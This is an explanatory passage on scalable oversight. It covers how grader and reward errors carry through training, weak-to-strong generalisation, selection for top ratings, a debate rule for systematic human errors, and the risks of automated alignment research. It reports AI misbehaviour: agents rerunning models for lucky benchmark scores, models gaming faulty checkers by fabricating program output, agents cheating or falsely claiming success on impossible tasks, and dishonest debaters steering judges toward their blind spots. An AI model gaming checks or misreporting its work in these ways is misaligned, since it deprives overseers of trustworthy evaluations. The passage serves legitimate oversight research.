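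Marked flaws would also help researchers explain why debate works less well on some questions. Recchia and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. Judges may find hard debates confusing without being drawn toward any particular kind of mistake, or debaters may find that false arguments work as well as true ones. Extra judges might fix the first problem, while the second would give debaters a reason to argue dishonestly. Researchers could tell the two problems apart by checking whether the arguments that persuade judges concern the real flaw.

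In a 2022 experiment, AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts (cited in an earlier version of Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). But checking a summary is much easier than checking a proof or a surgical decision. In the newer datasets, experts or models planted many of the flaws, which may not resemble the mistakes of a deceptive system.

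## Which labeling errors does a trained model inherit?

The judges in oversight experiments made some mistakes at random and shared others. A model trained on their verdicts could repeat both kinds, but it could also become more accurate than the judges. A vote averages several people's labels for one item, whereas training in effect averages labels across many items that the model treats as similar. A mistake therefore tends to survive training if the model can predict it from the item.

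### When wrong labels cancel out

Take a large set of proofs that look alike to a model, and let η be the share of them that deserve to pass. If graders flip each correct label with probability *f*, the share of "pass" labels on record is

η̃ = (1 − f)η + f(1 − η)

because sound proofs keep their "pass" with probability 1 − *f* and flawed ones gain a "pass" with probability *f*. Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives

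η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(η − ½)

If *f* is below ½, the factor 1 − 2*f* is positive, so "pass" is the more common recorded label exactly when it is the more common correct label. A model that learns the more common label for each kind of proof therefore gives the same answers it would have given if no grader had made a mistake. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that this holds even if *f* varies from item to item, as long as it is below ½ for every item.

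The result assumes a flexible model and plenty of data. If all the proofs of some kind are sound, graders who flip 20% of labels will pass 80% of the proofs, which is easy to tell from an even split. Graders who flip 45% will pass only 55%, and telling that from an even split takes dozens of times as many examples. The guarantee also covers only overall accuracy. Menon and colleagues show that the best classifier can change under a measure that gives extra weight to a rare class.

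The errors could instead be concentrated on one kind of proof. Graders might label almost everything correctly but pass 90% of the proofs that misapply one particular theorem. For those proofs, *f* is 0.9 and 1 − 2*f* is −0.8, so the recorded labels favour the wrong verdict. A model that can recognise such proofs will learn to pass them, and will do so more reliably with more data. The overall error rate might be only 2%, far lower than in the case where all the errors cancelled out.

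The table shows how voting and training differ for the three panels from earlier, whose members are each right 80% of the time. It gives the accuracy of a majority vote with very many voters and of an ideal model that learns from very many items with one label each.

| Panel | Majority vote | Model that can recognise the blind spot | Model that can't recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (independent errors) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
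| B (some shared errors) | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| C (all errors shared) | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Misprints in a textbook's answer section illustrate the last column. A vote could not remove them, because they would mislead everyone who relied on the book. For training, however, they are equivalent to random flips, because nothing about a question reveals that its answer has a misprint. A blind spot caused by a capability limit is usually easier to predict, because the items have something in common, such as a theorem that few graders know. The middle column is therefore probably more realistic for hard tasks.

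Nobody can confirm from the labels alone that *f* is below ½ everywhere. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) conclude that when the error rate varies between items, reliable learning requires either some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

### Does tolerance of noise answer the worry about raters?

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A system that learns their ratings perfectly also learns those errors, so it has learned something other than what the raters wanted. A common reply is that neural networks learn well from extremely noisy labels.

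Neural networks can learn to classify accurately from mostly wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were then correct, compared with 10 by chance, but the best network still got 91% of a clean test set right. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy even if almost 90% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

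Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, which is more like human error. They added 20 noisy labels for every correct one and biased them toward the digits that networks most easily confuse. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. The main effect of noise was to increase the amount of data needed. With 10 noisy labels per correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000. An optimist can argue that people are right more often than wrong about most things and that a large network needs little more than that. Where people do share an error, the derivation suggests that the damage is limited to those items.

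However, the noise in these experiments could depend on which digit an image showed but not on how the digit was drawn, so the correct label was the most common one for every kind of image the network could tell apart. A blind spot is more like raters labelling every seven with a crossbar as a four. A good network would learn the same error, however many sevens without a crossbar it saw. The damage also stays limited only if the affected items are as rare in use as in training, which may not be true of a system optimised to earn high ratings.

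A model's tolerance of noise therefore answers worries about careless raters, but not about shared misconceptions. It is unclear whether a capable model would learn those misconceptions. Modern language models learn from a vast amount of text before anyone rates their outputs, so a model may already have a good grasp of what makes a proof valid. The labels would then only need to direct it to use that knowledge. But the same text could teach it which mistakes people make.

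### Labels of equal accuracy with different errors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a way to study this at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. This is called weak-to-strong training, and the small model stands in for people who supervise a system abler than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

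PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap.

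An appendix to the paper examines how the type of error affects this result. In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues represented each question by many numerical features from a language model. The weak supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of these features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor's mistakes exactly. It largely did so, and was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were correct.

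They then started from correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the weak supervisor's. A student trained on these became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student trained on these was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and left the systematic ones.

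The researchers also made several sets of labels for ordinary language tasks, all with the same error rate. One set had errors on random items, another on the longest questions, and another on the questions on which a strong model was least confident. Results varied widely across the sets. Students kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned the errors on long questions. Graders who skim long proofs and pass them could produce similar errors, and a model could learn these without understanding anything about proofs.

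In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. This made copying the supervisor trivial, and the average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They had also developed a training method that encourages the student to make confident predictions of its own. It recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks, but 0.046 with the added sentence.

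This result shows how much the student's success had depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict. It doesn't show that the student had lost the ability to answer correctly, because every question included the weak answer and the student could get the same score by repeating it.

Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different errors from people. A future system that has read a lot of human writing may predict human judgments very well, whereas the students in their experiments were fairly bad at predicting the weak models' mistakes. The largest students copied fewer mistakes than the smaller ones, which is encouraging, but this trend could reverse with human supervisors.

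The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training text already contained many human-level answers to similar questions. A smaller experiment avoided that problem by using a newer image model whose earlier training included no labels. An old classifier with 56.6% accuracy then labeled pictures for it. The newer model reached 64.2% accuracy, which closed about 42% of the gap between the old classifier's accuracy and the 74.9% the newer model reached when it learned from correct labels.

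### Training on mistakes that people really made

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) tested human errors directly. It used tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Crowdworkers had later labeled the same words, and their majority label differed from the experts' for 20% of them.

Chong and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with wrong ones and trained a language model on the result. The model's accuracy against the expert labels stayed high when they chose the wrong labels at random or based them only on the correct part of speech. When they used labels from people who had disagreed with the experts, accuracy fell steadily as the share of these labels grew. They explain that human errors are related to the text, so a model can learn them.

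For the more challenging kinds of human error, a developer could easily miss the model's drop in accuracy against the expert labels, because its score appeared to rise when the test labels contained the same kind of error. The human errors were also harder for a program to find than random errors, because they differed less from the model's predictions.

Some of the crowd's "errors" may have followed a different convention for labeling a word, in which case part of the lost accuracy reflects a difference in convention. The language model was also small by current standards. Even so, the study is better evidence about human supervision than experiments that flip labels at random, because people actually gave these labels.

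### Which errors a student can represent

Later theory makes the idea of a copyable mistake more precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by linear methods, such as fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. In the simplest case,

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where all errors are average squared errors. Suppose a supervisor's error of 5 consists of one component of 4 and another of 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the student can represent only the small component, its error is 3. If it can represent only the large one, its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which the supervisors' own accuracy provides no clue as to which case applies.

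A more capable student should have a smaller error when trained on correct labels, but it may also be able to represent more of its supervisor's mistakes. Greater ability mostly helped the students in Burns and colleagues' main experiments, but the student that could use all the features of the science questions had the information it needed to copy its supervisor.

Comparing several supervisors can't reveal an error that they all share. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the best weight for the first of two supervisors could be either five eighths or three eighths, depending on which answers are correct. A modest number of correct labels can determine which weight is best, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the student's size. These proofs don't cover the way developers usually train large language models, which isn't linear.

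*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how a student model can correct its teacher's errors. For example, a weak teacher might recognise dogs by their faces but have to guess when a picture shows only a tail. It correctly labels pictures that show both, and the student can learn from these that tails indicate dogs too. The student then gets the tail-only pictures right, although half of their labels were wrong. In simulations with plentiful data, the student's advantage over its teacher appeared early in training and disappeared if training continued until the student matched every label.

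A similar process could help with proofs. Graders who don't know a theorem might still reject many proofs that misapply it, because those proofs also contain mistakes they recognise. But in Oh and colleagues' model, the teacher guesses on the hard items, so half of its labels there are wrong. Graders with a shared misconception would be wrong much more than half the time, and the theory gives no reason to expect the student to correct their errors.

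Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a more pessimistic result for biased labels. They study training directly on weak labels and a method called refinement, in which the strong model sees some weak labels as examples and then writes its own. Under their assumptions, both methods leave an error that no amount of data removes. They find that a statistical procedure that explicitly corrects for the weak labels can reach the right answers in the same setting, but consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

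### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer can also try to discard wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer was correct, using the model's internal activations. They then trained the student only on the answers that the network rated most trustworthy.

On five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, the weak model averaged 52.6%. A student model 20 times its size averaged 79.4% before further training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% after training on the most trustworthy weak labels, and 87.0% after training on correct labels. Filtering closed the gap between weak and correct labels, but that gap was only one point because the student scored well before training and improved a lot even with unfiltered labels.

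The network that rated the answers had to be trained on correct labels, although these could come from a different test. It worked well on new tests with the same format but less well when the type of task changed. If the supposedly correct labels contained the same misconception as the weak labels, the network would presumably learn to rate answers based on that misconception highly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work, and nobody can read a person's internal activations as they can a model's.

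*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes estimating how well each human judgment is likely to reflect what the labeler would really want, and adjusting the training accordingly. In its test, the resulting preference model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The approach depends on knowing where people are unreliable, so it can't easily correct for blind spots that no one has found.

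### Easy questions with correct answers

Another way to avoid a blind spot is to have people label only the items they can judge reliably, and rely on the model to extend what it learns to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Burns and colleagues tested it with chess puzzles from a website that rates each puzzle's difficulty by how often people solve it. They trained models only on correct answers to puzzles below a certain rating, then tested them on puzzles of all levels.

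Training on easy chess puzzles raised the average score across all test puzzles. Models trained on puzzles rated below 900 or 1200 often improved even on puzzles rated around 1500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 and above, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Results on language tasks were mixed. When Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty by the size of model needed to answer it, including harder items in training generally improved accuracy, even with the same amount of data, but large models trained only on easy items often did well too. Student models also did well after training on the 30% of items that GPT-4 judged easiest, though GPT-4's judgments may have been inaccurate enough to let in some hard items.

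The trust ratings in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' study worked partly in the same way, since they favoured easier chess puzzles. To measure this effect, the researchers trained students on randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty. Difficulty explained some of the benefit for small students but none for the two largest, so the correctness of the labels mattered too.

Easy-to-hard training also requires someone to decide which items are easy, and a blind spot can make a hard item look easy. A developer who selected items by the graders' confidence or agreement would keep a flawed proof that every grader confidently passed, and discard other proofs that the graders rightly found difficult. It would be safer to select items that specialists have checked or that a program can verify.

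### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely. The checker may compare an answer with an answer key, run tests on a program, or be a model acting as a judge. If it wrongly accepts a share *a* of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of correct ones, all at random, then

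expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × correct reward

Training compares the answers to a question with one another, so the constant *a* drops out, leaving the correct signal multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. If both rates equal *f*, this factor is 1 − 2*f*, the same as for flipped labels.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning down, as the formula predicts. In one study, a model from the Qwen family rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the experimenters had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed 50% of the rewards, which makes the factor zero, the model learned nothing. But the formula doesn't always predict the result, since a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were wrong.

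Experiments on Qwen models may also understate the harm from labeling errors. One Qwen model gained 21 points on the same test from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Its earlier training data may have included many of the test questions, or reinforcement may have strengthened skills it already had. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

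Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems for which they could always compute the right answer. They built different faults into the checker and trained two small models with each.

| The checker's fault | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
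| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Systematic rejections did fairly little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. Systematic acceptances were worse because a model could earn rewards without solving the problem. Accuracy reached about 86% with correct rewards, but it levelled off at 64% when the word "Certainly" triggered acceptance and fell to 0.6% when "python" did. Egashira and colleagues found that models using "Certainly" still tended to reason normally and mostly correctly, whereas "python" led the model to write a program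 and make up its output.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained models' accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues restricted the wrong answers that the checker accepted to numbers on one side of the correct one, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training. But the models ended up less accurate, probably because the checker's errors now pushed them consistently in one direction.

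Not every systematic error has such an effect. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained small models on programming tasks whose original tests sometimes accepted wrong programs, and compared them with models rewarded using a much larger set of tests. For the main model, the weaker tests inflated rewards by about 8 points during training, but after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task would probably help little on another, so the model may have had no general mistake to learn. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

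Mistakes in an answer key are persistent errors of this kind. If an author drops a minus sign, the model may never produce the same wrong answer, so it earns no reward on that question and learns nothing from it. A mistake that the model also tends to make is more dangerous, because training reinforces it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that used its own most common answers as the key. Only 37% of those answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because most of the model's other wrong answers didn't match the wrong key and so correctly earned no reward.

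Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested answer keys that contained a model's typical mistakes. Training on only wrong answers led to scores 8% to 10% lower on mathematics tests than training on correct ones. Earlier work had suggested that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that some of those answers were right, and removed them before training. Egashira and colleagues found that completely random answers did even more damage, so at very high error rates a plausible mistake can be less harmful than a random one.

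Zhu and Kang also trained models on real mistakes that people made when translating questions into database queries, and accuracy was 5% to 12% lower than with corrected data. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction designed for random errors failed on the mathematics data, even when it used the true error rates, and that only rechecking the answers helped.

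## What happens when a system is optimised against human judgments?

Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage it did, because training changed which answers the checker received. The same can happen when people do the rating. An audit might find that graders are wrong about only 1% of a system's ordinary answers. If the developer then selects or trains for high ratings, the answers that reach users may come mostly from that 1%.

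### Picking the top-rated answer

Suppose 1% of a system's answers contain a flaw that every grader misses, and graders score these answers as excellent. The developer has the system write *n* answers to each question and releases the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one answer in the pool has the flaw is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that a pool contains at least one flawed answer is about 10% for a pool of 10 answers, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. If no sound answer scores as high as a flawed one, a flawed answer wins whenever the pool contains one.

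On easy questions, many sound answers also get the top score. If a share *g* of all answers deserve that score, a share *q* get it because of the hidden flaw, and the developer picks at random among the top-scoring answers, the chosen answer is flawed with probability

q / (q + g)

When *q* is 1%, this is about 5% if one in five answers is truly excellent, but 91% if only one in a thousand is. The same blind spot therefore does much more harm on hard tasks, where excellent answers are rare.

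Random rating errors also distort selection, because the top-rated answer is often one that graders overrated. Suppose 100 answers deserve marks that average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and each grader's random error also has a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 100 deserves about 75.

| Graders per answer | Winner's average mark | Mark the winner deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 68 |
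| 5 | 77 | 73 |
| 25 | 76 | 75 |

With a single grader, the winner is much worse than its mark suggests, though still well above average. Using 25 graders removes nearly all of this exaggeration. The developer could also have new graders mark only the winner, since they would have no reason to repeat the first grader's error in its favour.

If the answers also include one that deserves 20 but looks like a 95 to every grader, that answer wins roughly four times in five with one grader per answer. It loses the rest of the time because a sound answer gets a very lucky mark. With 25 graders per answer, it wins almost every time, because the extra graders remove most of the random error that sometimes let a sound answer win. New graders of the same kind would also give the bad answer 95.

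*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a real case of selection under random error. Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery, and scored each method on benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven problems where the study compared them. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore biased upwards. The human researchers contributed only 30 ideas across the seven problems and could not revise them.

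Some of the agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitoring program caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun. For their later tests, Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents had never seen, then tested the chosen method in an audit that had played no part in the choice. This protects well against luck, but it would not help if the benchmarks and the audit all failed to detect the same kind of deception.

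Training for high ratings has a similar effect to selection, even though nobody sees a pool of rejected answers. If the flawed kind of answer starts at a 1% share and each round of training doubles its odds relative to all others, its share grows to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten, while the average rating rises. Experiments have found that training a language model on human approval can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

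### A debate rule for errors in unknown places

Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding one AI system for exposing flaws in the other's case. But a person still has to judge the points the two systems dispute, and the judges in debate experiments were often wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute proposes a way for debate to tolerate some of these errors.

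The theory of debate starts from a procedure that would give safe answers if anyone could run it in full. Typically, the procedure splits a question into smaller ones, splits those again, and asks a person the smallest ones. Debate avoids most of this work by following only the parts in dispute. Irving models the person as an oracle, which the procedure can consult but not look inside. The oracle *H* takes a question *x* and returns an answer with some randomness, since people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

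The procedure can overcome the randomness by asking enough times, but it can avoid a systematic error only by finding other questions to ask. Irving considers this a lot to demand. He makes a weaker assumption instead, that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution, meaning a description of how often each question comes up.

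In the proposed debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If people get no more than a share ε of the questions wrong, Bob can choose exactly those questions and supply the right answers, so a false statement should lose. Irving shows that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if her statement has an argument that survives errors on any share ε of the questions. He is less sure about debaters of limited ability, who could overrule only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

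This caution means that true statements can also lose. Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions, each about whether one patient's record shows improvement, and ε is 1%. If people see improvement in 7,000 records and Alice claims that most patients improved, Bob can overrule 100 answers and still lose. But if Alice defends a proof that depends on whether one theorem covers every starting point, Bob needs to overrule only that answer. Alice then loses even if she is right, unless she can support the proof another way. Her loss therefore shows only that the claim isn't secure against human error.

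Bob's set of questions would usually be too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Each time the debate reaches a question for the human, Cliff says whether Bob may overrule the answer, and is then reset so earlier questions can't influence him. The organisers test Cliff on a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff has to have worked out nearly all of Bob's strategy in advance.

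### Questions that trained debaters choose

The rule depends heavily on which questions μ describes. μ could be the ordinary distribution, the mix of questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, the mix that reaches the human after the debaters have trained to win.

Irving warns that judges' error rate on ordinary questions could be very different from their error rate when a dishonest debater influences which questions they see. Suppose judges get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, all of them about theorems that hold only "almost everywhere". A dishonest debater that has learned that these questions help it win could steer debates toward them until they make up 60% of what the judges see. The judges would then be wrong 60% of the time, even though a test on ordinary questions would still show a 1% error rate.

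Judges' ordinary error rate, ε, limits the error rate debaters can induce if debaters can't change the mix of questions too much. If they ask no kind of question more than *k* times as often as people normally meet it, the judges' error rate is at most *k* × ε. With ε at 1%, judges could be wrong at most 5% of the time under a fivefold limit, but they could be wrong every time under a hundredfold limit.

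Irving notes that developers can always read the induced distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour, but may not know the ordinary one. It therefore makes sense to measure judges' errors on the questions that come up in debates. But further training can change those questions, so developers would have to repeat the measurement as the debaters improve. They would also need correct answers to compare with the judges'.

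### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answer. The discussion also included a pessimistic comparison, in which an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the person, and the debate is about one particular program. Because the answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of all the answers the oracle could give, Bob can overrule every one of them, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

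Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. Comparing those with the judges' answers would give some information about ε, provided the organisers also know μ. For example, if such a team rechecked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, the judges' error rate would probably be below 1%. But this check counts only the mistakes that the team can recognise, and the second reviewers of FrontierMath apparently missed most of that test's errors.

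Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stopped making progress on the tasks developers cared about, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the method can while remaining useful, but it doesn't show that people's actual error rate is below the chosen value. If useful work becomes impossible at an ε of 2% and judges are wrong on 10% of the questions, the chosen ε will be too low.

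### AI systems that do safety research

Several AI developers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help people judge whether the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Irving is one of the paper's four authors.

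Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a model that behaved honestly in a test will also behave honestly in use. Researchers can't measure the second directly, so they have to judge how much the test reveals. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes of AI agents may be harder to find:

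- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
- Agents that share training data and internal parameters are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully.
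- The arguments may eventually depend on concepts that people can't follow.

Training on approval works like the selection example, so it is a strong reason for concern wherever human approval decides which research gets rewarded. The file name example is less worrying in the long run, because reviewers can check for that mistake once they know about it. Arguments that humans can't understand would be the clearest case of a capability limit.

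Some evidence already suggests that the volume of output is a problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in which each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents cut corners when they can't do the work, but people caught these cases. The claim that agents' research will contain more *undetected* errors than human research is still a prediction, and testing it would require a way to find the errors that reviewers missed.

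In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why safety research may lack this kind of correction. A company can test whether an agent makes money by giving it a small trading account and accepting the loss if it fails, but it can't safely release a very powerful system to find out whether it is dangerous. Safer tests are available, but they are less direct, and someone has to judge how much they reveal about the real case.

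### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, they may all fail together.

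Suppose the assessors start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, against scheming, so the risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would be as likely as a safe one to produce all ten results. The risk is then about 17%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would not noticeably reduce it.

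Connections between studies can be hard to find. Three groups of papers may depend on one another even if no two of them appear related, and a new ability in the next model could invalidate many results at once. Assessors could instead rely on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from engineering, where safety assessors draw networks of which pieces of evidence depend on which.

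Existing debate methods don't solve this problem, because they break a claim into steps that a person can accept or reject, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain evidence. Irving's rule allows for mistakes that occur together, since Bob may choose any set of answers within the limit. But in the example of the ten papers, a judge could correctly answer every question about each paper and still reach the wrong conclusion by treating the papers as independent.

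### How strong are the replies?

Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made a more hopeful case in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could understand its work because it would be working at their level in their own field. He admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, but says that the judgments these tasks require take up only a small part of researchers' time.

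For the remaining judgments, Leike suggests letting models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would catch lucky results like those in Chen and colleagues' study, but it would do little about a mistaken assumption shared by every copy of the model. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about science in general, saying that it corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes. The commenter adds that research involves small judgments throughout, such as which results to plot, so nobody can check them all separately.

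Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is fairly optimistic about experimental work because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects some other kinds of alignment research to be much harder to evaluate. This is broadly consistent with Bowkis and colleagues' argument, since they too are most concerned about the step from experimental results to a conclusion about safety.

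People may also trust AI research less once they know that it contains mistakes. This would make them slower to accept good results, but less likely to become overconfident. But discounting each paper separately doesn't account for the chance that an assumption they all share is wrong. If the assessors treat each of the ten results as only 1.5 times as likely when the model is safe as when it is unsafe, instead of twice as likely, they will still put the risk at about 1.7%, a tenth of the true figure. They would have to discount the whole group of papers for the chance that the shared theory is wrong.

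Chen and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using benchmarks, instead of people's impressions, to judge whether a method works. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour on tests that the agents had not optimised for, and worked on larger models. This is good evidence that agents can do useful safety research when success is measurable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to the open-ended work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

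People still have to choose the benchmarks, and a flaw in one can affect every method optimised against it. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The main experiments therefore used three to five benchmarks for each problem, and the combined score fell to zero if a method failed to improve any of them.

The study also had to check that the safer models hadn't lost other abilities. It rejected a method only if the loss was clearly larger than chance could explain, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten winning models, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but chance alone would rarely lower all ten scores. Random error in the individual tests had hidden a systematic loss that a larger set of test questions could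 have revealed.
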